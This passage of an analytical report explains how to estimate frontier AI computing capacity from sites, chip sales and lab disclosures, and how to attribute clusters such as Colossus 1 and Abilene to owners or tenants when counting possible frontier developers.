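| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 | Mostly Amazon Trainium2 |
| Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C |

Efficiency also improves over time. Epoch AI finds that since mid-2024 the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven. Electrical power is easier to observe, but using it alone to count who could train a frontier model would rank owners of old or inefficient chips too high.

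### From chip sales to an owner's fleet

Adding up known sites misses those that nobody has found. A second approach avoids this by starting from chip sales. Epoch AI takes the revenue that vendors such as Nvidia report, uses average prices to estimate how many chips they sold, and divides the chips among the buyers.

Custom chips are easy to attribute because all TPUs count as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's. The assumption about TPUs will soon be less reliable, because Broadcom, which supplies them, plans to sell some to outside customers such as Anthropic.

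Nvidia's customers are harder to separate because Nvidia does not publish a revenue figure for each. It has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for the split. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google's parent company Alphabet at 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, more than twice as many as any other hyperscaler.

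The researchers then compare the result with each company's capital spending. They first attributed 11% of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue to Meta, the same share as the year before. That would have meant Meta was spending a shrinking part of its investment on Nvidia chips during an AI building boom, so they raised the estimate to about 13%. The correction is sensible, but it shows that these figures depend partly on judgment.

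By this method, Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 4.3 to 5.9 million. Google's sites in the data center dataset held only 1.6 million five months later. Some of the purchased chips were not yet running, but most of the gap is probably chips at sites the dataset doesn't cover. Counting only known sites would therefore capture about a third of Google's estimated computing power.

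The sales method can't show where the chips are or whether they could work as one cluster, and it groups many smaller buyers under "Other". It is also not fully independent of the site estimates. Epoch AI derives SpaceXAI's fleet, and part of Amazon's, from their data centers, so for these two companies agreement between the methods is weaker evidence that the estimates are right.

### From power or spending to the capacity a lab uses

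OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips, so site ownership and chip purchases don't show how much computing power they have. A third approach starts from the lab.

OpenAI has disclosed that it used 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales that year, shifted slightly to allow for installation time. It then converts each type of chip to H100e, as it would for a site. The result for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

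The largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only IT power or also cooling and other overhead. The researchers think there is a 90% chance that the figures cover only IT power. If they include overhead, the estimate could drop to little more than 1 million.

Spending provides a separate check:

capacity = yearly spending rate ÷ (price of one H100e for an hour × 8,760 hours)

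OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because OpenAI's capacity was growing fast, Epoch AI estimates how quickly the company was spending at the end of each year, then divides that rate by the prices at the time. This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, only 6% less than the estimate based on power.

The two methods' agreement for 2025 is encouraging but partly lucky. For the end of 2024, they gave 384,000 and 506,000 H100e, a difference of almost a third. Their error ranges overlap in both years, so a reasonable estimate for 2025 is that OpenAI had between 1.2 and 2.2 million H100e.

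The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it comes mainly from a competitor. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI relied mainly on that figure to estimate that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The site estimates partly support Epoch AI's estimate. Two Amazon campuses that probably serve Anthropic together held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs.

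Computing power is even harder to estimate for the AI labs inside Google and Meta, because their parent companies also use chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI has to estimate each lab's share. It puts Google DeepMind's at 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.01 to 2.55 million. Its researchers concede that the shares involve "significant guesswork".

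### How large the errors are

For sites that have held the record for computing power, Epoch AI expects 80% of its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, and 80% of its estimated opening dates to be within three months. For other sites, it expects the same share to fall within wider margins, a factor of 1.5 and six months, because it has less public information about them and has studied them less.

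If the estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.3, Colossus 2 holds between 1.1 and 1.9 million H100e, and New Carlisle holds between 630,000 and 1.06 million. New Carlisle's range includes the estimates for several other sites, so the exact order of sites in the middle of a ranking means little. Near a threshold, the uncertainty can also change the count. An ordinary site with an estimated 400,000 H100e could plausibly hold anything from 270,000 to 600,000, so it would be unclear whether its owner passed a threshold of 500,000.

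Adding up many sites reduces random errors, since some estimates will be too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce errors that the sites share. If Epoch AI overestimates the efficiency of Google's TPUs, it overestimates the computing power of every Google site.

Estimates from chip sales have a different problem. They can include chips that are not running yet. Vendors record a sale when they deliver the hardware, and the chips may then spend weeks or months in storage, in transit or in half-finished server rooms. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. When purchases grow quickly, even a short delay affects a large share of a company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were in operation, and 74% of Meta's. New products can take longer. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months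 in early 2025.

Measuring computing power by peak 8-bit speed adds an error that better satellite images can't fix. Epoch AI uses this measure because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, but peak speed is a poor guide to how fast a chip will train a model. This matters most for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. A developer could therefore probably do less with the 81,000 H100e at Horinger than with the same number at an Nvidia site.

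The researchers estimated all these error ranges themselves. Outsiders have little to test them against, since Epoch AI had obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases. Its predictions were almost exactly right in both, but two cases are too few to confirm an error range.

### How much of the world's capacity the datasets cover

Coverage of global AI computing capacity has improved since March 2025, when Pilz and colleagues covered 10 to 20% with a different dataset. Epoch AI estimated that its data center dataset covered 26% at the end of March 2026, with 5.2 million H100e in operation out of the 20.2 million that vendors had sold through 2025. The share had risen to 44% by September 2026 and 46% by early December, mostly because researchers kept adding sites. The 46% estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%.

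Epoch AI's dataset misses half of the world's capacity. This is less of a problem for counting the largest sites, where coverage is probably much better, because Epoch AI looks for those first and they are the hardest to hide.

Much of the missing capacity is probably at smaller sites, especially those below 100 MW. A 100 MW site full of GB200s would hold about 120,000 H100e, less than a tenth as much as Colossus 2. Leaving out one such site would not change a list of the largest sites, but leaving out dozens that belong to the same company would badly distort an estimate of its total fleet, so the estimates from chip sales are also needed.

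Coverage is thinner outside the United States. Permits are often harder to find online, and substations in China are often inside buildings, where they are harder to see from above. Epoch AI tries to compensate by including smaller sites abroad than it would in the United States. Even so, its June 2026 list left out Horinger, where it now estimates that chips had been running for a year. Epoch AI says it may have missed a large foreign site. A count of American cluster owners is therefore much more reliable than a worldwide count.

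### Announced, planned and operating capacity

Company announcements often make sites sound further along than they are. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that Amazon's New Carlisle site became "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven of its 30 planned buildings were operating. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 300,000 H100e at the time, about a sixth of what Epoch expects it to have in 2028.

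The gap was also large at Colossus 2. Elon Musk announced that the site had reached 1 GW, with 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that, according to a satellite image from Epoch AI, it had only 350 MW of cooling. SpaceX's stock market filing of May 2026 also contradicts him, giving about 1 GW for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. The filing is better evidence than a social media post because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in such filings.

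Independent forecasts can also be too optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach 1 GW of total facility power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Meta's Prometheus in May. Its later estimates, with its usual allowance for overhead, imply that New Carlisle reached that level around March and Colossus 2 around June. In late November 2026, Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power, or at most about 950 MW in total. These forecasts were off by months, while Musk's announcement was off by hundreds of megawatts, but anyone counting next year's clusters should still expect some to be late.

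Readers can often tell from the wording of an announcement whether the capacity exists. "Will ultimately draw" describes a plan, and a number of gigawatts with no date usually does too. A permit or power contract limits what the owner may build or use, but the owner may never reach that limit. Physical evidence is stronger. A building with complete cooling equipment and connected power is probably running, while one with a finished roof but half its generators missing probably isn't. Even for a running site, the capacity figure is the most it can draw. Epoch AI puts typical average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

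Epoch AI lists current and projected power separately, and the two can differ greatly. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is among the five largest planned data centers on its list, at 1,632 MW, but in June 2026 Epoch AI expected no chips to be running there before 2028. Projections also depend on chips that owners have yet to install. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's IT power will grow by two-thirds by 2028 and its computing power will more than quadruple. If Google's future chips arrive late or are slower than expected, the site could have far less computing power than projected even if the buildings are finished on time.

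## Deciding who controls a cluster: owner, financier, operator or tenant

After estimating how much computing power a site holds, analysts have to decide which company to count it for. This is easy when Google runs its own models on its own chips at a campus. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, SpaceX controls the chips and Anthropic has rented all of them since May 2026, so the site would appear under different companies in a list of owners and a list of users.

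Several companies can have a role at one site. The owner holds title to the chips, the operator runs the site, the tenant rents its capacity, and the user runs its models there. A financier may have paid for some or all of the hardware. The tenant and the user are usually the same company, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers.

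### What each role allows a company to do

Three powers matter when counting possible frontier developers: starting a training run, refusing one and taking the capacity back. The table shows who usually has each power, though a contract can change the details.

| Layer and who holds it | Start a run | Refuse a run | Take the capacity back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building (landlord) | No | Only by refusing to lease the building | The building, when the lease ends |
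| Chips (owner) | Yes, on chips it hasn't rented out | Yes, by turning away a tenant | Yes, when the contract ends or allows it |
| Money (financier) | No | Only by refusing to fund the chips | Usually only after a default |
| Operation (operator) | No | Physically yes, but normally in breach of contract | No |
| Contract for capacity (tenant) | Yes | Yes, by giving the chips other work | No |
| Models (user) | Yes, on capacity it rents or owns | Yes, for its own models | No |

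Whoever runs a site has physical control of the servers and could switch them off in minutes, even if the contract gives it no right to do so. But an operator that did this would lose its business and still could not train a model, because it has neither the staff nor the right to use its customer's chips.

Landlords and financiers have the most influence before a site opens. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from the cloud company Lambda, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $34.9 billion of that commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on the building. Once the chips are running, only the owner and the tenant can realistically decide to start a frontier training run, so the cluster should be counted under one of them.

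### Colossus 1, from xAI to Anthropic

xAI built Colossus 1 in 2024 to train its Grok models, as Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, recounts. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and the site came with it. On May 6, SpaceX and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would rent the whole site, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Musk said the same day that he would dissolve xAI as a separate company and call the business SpaceXAI, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic signs computing deal with SpaceX to meet AI demand*.

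Willison (2026) reports in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. SpaceX had also struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, which made the site easier to spare.

SpaceX published the terms on May 20 in its prospectus, the document a company files with regulators before selling shares to the public. Willison (2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX added in its final prospectus in June that neither could give notice during the first three months.

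Those terms lasted only until the autumn. Anthropic filed its own prospectus on October 26, and it describes larger agreements that are harder to leave early. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the two filings:

| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion, from December |
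| Total if the agreements run to the end | $43.75 to $46.25 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side can first give notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

SpaceX could therefore get some of the chips back in early April 2027 at the earliest, and the rest at the end of May.

SpaceX may have another way to reclaim the capacity. After the May announcement, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could take it back if Anthropic's models did things that "harm humanity", but he didn't say who would judge that. The condition was not in the companies' press release, and Roytburg reports that it is unclear whether the contract includes it. A social media post is weak evidence of a legal right, so a count should not rely on it. The 90-day clause gives SpaceX much the same power anyway, after a wait and without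 having to show harm.

SpaceX seems to have wanted that power. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short contract term. When staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, asked why SpaceX had not filed the full agreements, SpaceX's lawyers replied that the business did not substantially depend on them. If Anthropic left, they wrote, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models.

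This reply helps show how SpaceX, the owner, sees its options, but the company had a legal reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by the third quarter one customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, and that Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic. SpaceX can take the chips back, but it would then have to replace or forgo about $5 billion of revenue a quarter.

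### How many chips Anthropic rents

Reports of the deal give two chip counts, and both are right. The first announcement gave the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, while SpaceX's June prospectus gave roughly 325,000 across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Between the two dates, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said the company would add GB200 capacity at Colossus 2 during June, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

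Subtracting one number from the other leaves about 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2. *SpaceX*, in the newsletter robonomics, gives about 95,000. The two figures are compatible because Colossus 1 has somewhat more than 220,000 GPUs.

The second batch matters more than its size suggests, because the chips are faster. Epoch AI estimates that all of Colossus 1 holds 276,000 H100e. At 2.53 H100e per GB200 chip, the addition at Colossus 2 comes to:

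105,000 × 2.53 ≈ 266,000 H100e

The number of GPUs Anthropic rented grew by about half between the announcement and the prospectus, while its computing power from SpaceX nearly doubled, to about 542,000 H100e. An analyst who counted only Colossus 1 would have missed about half of that computing power.

### Google's contract and SpaceXAI's remaining share

Google signed a similar contract with SpaceX on June 5, 2026, agreeing to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) adds that Google could cancel if SpaceX did not deliver the chips by September 30, with a one-month grace period. After December 31, 2026, either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. In late November, Musk said Google wanted more capacity (Kowalski, *Musk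 Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, 2026).

These chips are probably at Colossus 2, because Anthropic has all of Colossus 1. If they are GB200s or the similar GB300s, they add up to about 278,000 H100e. They hardly affect Google's place in a count, since Google already owned an estimated 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. They matter much more for judging SpaceXAI, because it can't use them for Grok while Google has them.

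The prices of the two contracts give a rough idea of how much SpaceXAI has kept. In June, Anthropic was due to pay about $2,300 a month for each H100e, and Google about $3,300. Anthropic's payments have since risen by about $1.85 billion a month. That would buy some 800,000 H100e at Anthropic's earlier price or 560,000 at Google's. If all of the new capacity is at Colossus 2, which holds about 1.475 million H100e, the calculation is:

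1,475,000 − 266,000 (Anthropic, June) − 278,000 (Google) − 560,000 to 800,000 (Anthropic, October) ≈ 130,000 to 370,000 H100e

By this estimate, SpaceXAI has kept between a tenth and a quarter of the world's largest AI site for itself and Cursor. The true share could be larger. Anthropic says short-term capacity costs it significantly more than capacity under its long contracts, so its October price may be higher than either of the June prices, in which case the money would buy fewer chips. SpaceX may also supply some of the capacity from other sites. But even if SpaceXAI kept twice the upper estimate, its competitors would still be using half of the site.

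### OpenAI and Anthropic as tenants elsewhere

The two best-known independent AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, normally rent their computing power. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic's have been Amazon and Google. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of its computing power, according to Epoch AI.

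At some of the largest American sites, an AI developer uses chips that another company owns. OpenAI uses Oracle's chips at Abilene, Anthropic uses Amazon's at New Carlisle, and Microsoft shares its chips at the Fairwater sites with OpenAI.

The owners differ in what they would do with the chips if the tenant left. Microsoft and Amazon both have divisions that work on large models, though Epoch AI judges them much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. Oracle uses its AI chips mainly to supply cloud customers, so if OpenAI left Abilene, Oracle would be far more likely to look for another tenant than to train a frontier model there.

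Anthropic's prospectus gives the clearest view of how such contracts bind a tenant. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, lists the minimum amounts that the company has promised its three big cloud suppliers, whether or not it uses the capacity:

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $114.5 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
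| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also cancel Microsoft capacity that is never delivered. These terms make it hard for Anthropic to leave. It is much less clear from them whether a supplier could force Anthropic out, which matters more for control.

Anthropic's suppliers also compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies have to list remote dangers in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that a supplier plans to do this. Anthropic has reduced the risk by spreading its work across several suppliers and four families of chips, so several competing companies would have to act at about the same time to cut off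 most of its computing power.

Tenants use rented chips to develop models as well as to serve customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving users of its Claude models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

An individual site can have a different mix of training and inference. The Deep Dive reports that Anthropic rented the Colossus capacity mainly for inference. That capacity still counts, because using chips in Memphis to answer users' requests frees others for training elsewhere.

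### When the owner is more than one party

The largest new sites often don't have a single owner that bought the chips with its own money. Joint ventures and special purpose vehicles are both common. In a joint venture, two or more companies own a project together. A special purpose vehicle is a company that exists only to hold certain assets, such as a building full of chips. Investors fund the vehicle, which buys the assets and rents them to an AI company. The AI company avoids paying the full price at the start, and the investors get the rent.

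Epoch AI says outside investors or developers co-own some of xAI's data centers, and will co-own Meta's Hyperion site, through arrangements of this kind. It still counts these sites for xAI and Meta. It says it assigns ownership informally and advises against using its figures to judge the companies' financial ownership.

It makes sense to count Hyperion as Meta's. Meta's partners want a return on their money, and there is no sign that they want to train a model. As long as Meta has the use of the site, it can decide what to run there, whoever owns it. Joint ownership would matter if Meta stopped renting or fell behind on its payments, because its partners would then have a say in who used the site next.

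Sources differ on who owns SpaceXAI's chips. Forlini describes the GPUs that Anthropic rents as SpaceX's own, but according to the Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald, xAI "raised capital to rent the chips" for its sites in Tennessee and Mississippi. Both statements could be true of different chips. Where SpaceXAI leases chips from investors and rents them to Anthropic, it is both a tenant and a landlord. It could take those chips back from Anthropic on 90 days' notice, but keep them only for as long as its own lease lasted.

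Anthropic is starting to divide the roles even further. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and places them in buildings that other companies develop and run for it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first of these facilities opened in 2026 and that Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operating services. The chipmaker Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic for five years at a time. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Broadcom also finances the rent with up to $42 billion of notes at 9% interest, and Anthropic can add the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash.

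At such a site, Anthropic owns neither the building nor the chips, but it chooses both and decides what to train. Counting by owner would credit the cluster to a leasing company that will never train a model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment, but at the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

Financiers have some power over what gets built. Anthropic's amended prospectus, filed on November 2, lists about $895 billion of commitments. About $214 billion of that can be cancelled or depends on conditions, such as a supplier raising the money or getting permits. Almost all of those payments fall after September 2027. Lenders who lose confidence could therefore lower a forecast for 2028, but they have little effect on a count of the chips running in late 2026.

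Google and Amazon are financiers too, because they own shares in Anthropic. Zinner reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. The shares that Google and Amazon bought in 2026 carry no votes. The agreements also cap Google's stake at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, though each investor can waive its own cap. The money lets these suppliers influence how fast Anthropic grows, but gives them no direct power to choose which models it trains.

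### The case for counting owners

When an AI developer uses chips that a cloud company provides, Epoch AI's ownership data counts them for the cloud company. The main argument for this is that an owner can withhold capacity by turning a customer away, favoring one laboratory over another or keeping the chips for its own models. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data center controls how people can apply AI. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that in 2024 OpenAI took capacity originally meant for Musk, so who gets a site can change even before it is finished.

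Owners also remain when a contract ends. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic and Google run to 2029 at the latest, and either side can end them much sooner. A count that lists Anthropic as controlling Colossus 1 could be out of date by the summer of 2027, when SpaceX would probably still own it. Owners are easier to identify too, because permits and company accounts often name them, while many rental contracts stay secret.

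This argument is much weaker when the tenant has a long contract. An owner that has rented out its chips cannot use them, and if it breaks the agreement it could owe damages and scare off other customers. A long contract can even outlast the hardware. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon runs to April 2036, almost ten years from now, while Anthropic leases its Broadcom equipment for only five years at a time. The chips now at New Carlisle will probably be too old to matter for frontier training by the time the Amazon agreement ends, and Amazon's right to get them back then does not affect who can train a frontier model in 2026.

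The argument from withholding is much stronger for SpaceX, because it can give notice within months, but it would still have to want the chips more than the rent. Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, told Roytburg in May that he gave the Anthropic deal an 80% chance of still existing in two years. He thought the contract's wording was a smaller risk than Musk changing his mind.

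### The case for counting tenants

Tenants decide what to train and keep the results. At Abilene, OpenAI, not Oracle, chooses the design, the data and the length of a training run. According to SpaceX's June 5 filing, Google retains ownership of its AI models and data. If SpaceX ended a contract after a tenant finished training a model, the tenant would lose access to the chips but still have the model.

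Counting owners can give the wrong list of frontier developers. It would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic almost entirely, although both have trained leading models on rented chips. It would instead include Oracle, which mainly rents its chips to others.

The best reply is that a tenant's ability may be temporary. Replacing a large site takes far longer than losing one:

- A contract with SpaceX can end on 90 days' notice.
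- A final run on the scale of Grok 4 would take about ten weeks on 100,000 H100s.
- Anthropic generally arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available.
- Building a gigawatt site takes at least a year.

A tenant that received notice could finish a run already under way, and perhaps even start and finish one of that length. It might then have to wait a year or more for replacement capacity, unless another owner had chips to spare. Owners sometimes do. In July 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Meta was in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic, in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years. But few owners could replace all of Anthropic's SpaceX capacity at short notice.

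The reply shows that a tenant's position can be fragile, but a tenant in that position may still be able to train a frontier model now. Tenants are therefore the better basis for counting current contenders, as long as the count also shows which of them could soon lose their chips.

### A rule for attributing a site

The following rule counts tenants but keeps a record of the owner's power:

1. Count chips for the company that can choose to train its own models on them and has the use of them for at least the next three months.
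2. If several companies share a site, divide the chips between them and never count a chip twice. If nobody knows the shares, give a range for each company.
3. Mark capacity as recallable if another company can take it back within a year, and name that company.
4. Leave out landlords, operators and financiers unless they also have the use of the chips.

Three months is slightly longer than a final training run on the scale of Grok 4. The one-year limit reflects how far ahead Anthropic arranges its capacity. Both limits are matters of judgment. With a six-month minimum, SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic would fail the test in early December 2026, because SpaceX could take back some of the chips in April 2027 and the rest just before the six months ended.

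Applied to five sites in December 2026, the rule gives these results:

| Site | Who owns the chips | Whose models run there | Count it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX, possibly with outside investors | Anthropic | Anthropic, recallable by SpaceX |
| Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Fairwater | Microsoft | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft and OpenAI, each for its share |
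| Hyperion | Meta and its partners, once chips arrive | None yet | Nobody yet, then Meta |

Colossus 1 and New Carlisle both count toward Anthropic's total, but its access to Colossus 1 is less secure. Cape Fear Advisors notes that, of the agreements Anthropic describes, only those with SpaceX let either side end them on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX reclaimed its chips, the loss would hurt Anthropic, but it would still belong on a list of contenders because it would keep New Carlisle's 818,000 H100e and its capacity from Google and Microsoft.

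Fairwater is the hardest of the five clusters to assign. Assigning it all to OpenAI would understate what Microsoft could train, and assigning it all to Microsoft would repeat the mistake of counting only owners. Until the companies say how they divide the chips, each one's share could be anywhere from almost none to almost all. The count should therefore check whether either company meets the threshold only if it has almost all of the site.

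Colossus 2 also has to be divided among several companies. The chips that Anthropic and Google rent there count for them, though SpaceX can recall those chips. The rest count for SpaceXAI, except any that Cursor uses for its own models. On the rough estimate above, SpaceXAI can train on no more than about 370,000 H100e at the site today. It could have several times as many by the summer of 2027 if it gave both tenants notice as soon as the contracts allow. A count for late 2026 should use the smaller number, and a forecast for 2027 should show both.

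## Setting the bar: how much capacity a frontier training run needs

SpaceXAI has probably kept no more than 370,000 H100e of Colossus 2 for itself and Cursor. Whether that is enough to compete at the frontier depends on how much computing power a frontier training run needs. Developers now rarely publish the size of their runs, so any bar has to be based on estimates.

### From chips to training compute and back

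The formula for training compute needs the length of the run in seconds:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × seconds

An H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit peak. If 100,000 of them run for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilization, the result is:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The same formula gives the cluster size for a run of known size. For 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days:

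10²⁷ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 325,000 H100s

That is equivalent to about 128,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, 141,000 of Google's TPU v7, or 490,000 of Amazon's Trainium2. Amazon had roughly that many Trainium2 chips in Indiana in October 2025. Epoch AI (2026) counts each TPU v7 as 2.3 H100e.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes the example in one respect, except the last, which changes two.

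| Assumption | H100s needed for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 40% utilization, 16-bit numbers, 90 days | 325,000 |
| 30% utilization | 430,000 |
| 20% utilization | 650,000 |
| 45 days | 650,000 |
| 180 days | 160,000 |
| 8-bit numbers | 160,000 |
| 8-bit numbers and 30% utilization | 220,000 |

Utilization is the hardest of these to observe from outside. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also uses 40%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for pre-training by two Chinese developers. Their H800 chips have the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links. At the 11% reported for SpaceXAI, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 1.2 million H100s.

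Reinforcement learning lowers average utilization further, because most of it is inference (generating attempts), which uses the chips' arithmetic less fully than training does. Denain and Wu put its utilization at 5 to 20% in their text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. If half of the 10²⁷ FLOP comes from reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and half from pre-training at 40%, average utilization is 16% and the run needs about 810,000 H100s for 90 days. Many of those chips can be outside the main cluster, so the developer mostly needs more total capacity rather than a larger main cluster.

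Training for longer is the easiest way to manage with fewer chips, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that spends a year on one run can be overtaken by a competitor that starts later. Epoch AI expects that runs could stop getting longer around 2027, after which developers would have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in training compute.

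In theory, training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halves the number of chips needed, but the gain is usually smaller because developers keep the parts of the calculation that need more precision in 16 bits. Denain and Wu use a chip's peak 16-bit speed unless a developer says otherwise, while Epoch AI's site estimates use the peak 8-bit speed.

### How large the leading runs have been

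Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, still had the largest training run with a widely used public estimate. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed it as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The next table compares it with other leading models of the period.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Outside estimate |
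| Grok 3 | February 2025 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Outside estimate |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Less than 10²⁶ FLOP | Anthropic |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Cluster size and length of run, at 40% utilization |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Scaled up from Grok 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Inferred from OpenAI's training methods |

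Only the Claude 3.7 Sonnet row comes from a developer. Willison quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who heard from Anthropic, after writing about the model, that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

The GPT-4.5 estimate shows how indirect the evidence can be. Epoch AI had little evidence of the FLOP total, so it estimated the cluster size and the training duration instead. Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate suggested 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The run probably lasted from May to September 2024, and Epoch AI allowed for 90 to 165 days. The high ends of both ranges together give a total almost five times that of the low ends.

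Grok 4's figure looks more precise than it is. Epoch AI estimates that the model took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but it derived the hours from what xAI had said about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much larger Grok 4's run was. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by those hours gives 565 trillion operations per second per chip. That is 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, which would be remarkably high, or 29% of its 8-bit peak, which is ordinary. Either xAI did much of the training in 8 bits, or the estimate of total FLOP or H100-hours is inaccurate.

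Epoch AI has even less information about many models. To find those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to exceed that level. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it depends on scores rising with training compute. A developer that reaches the same score with better methods could appear to have used more compute than it did.

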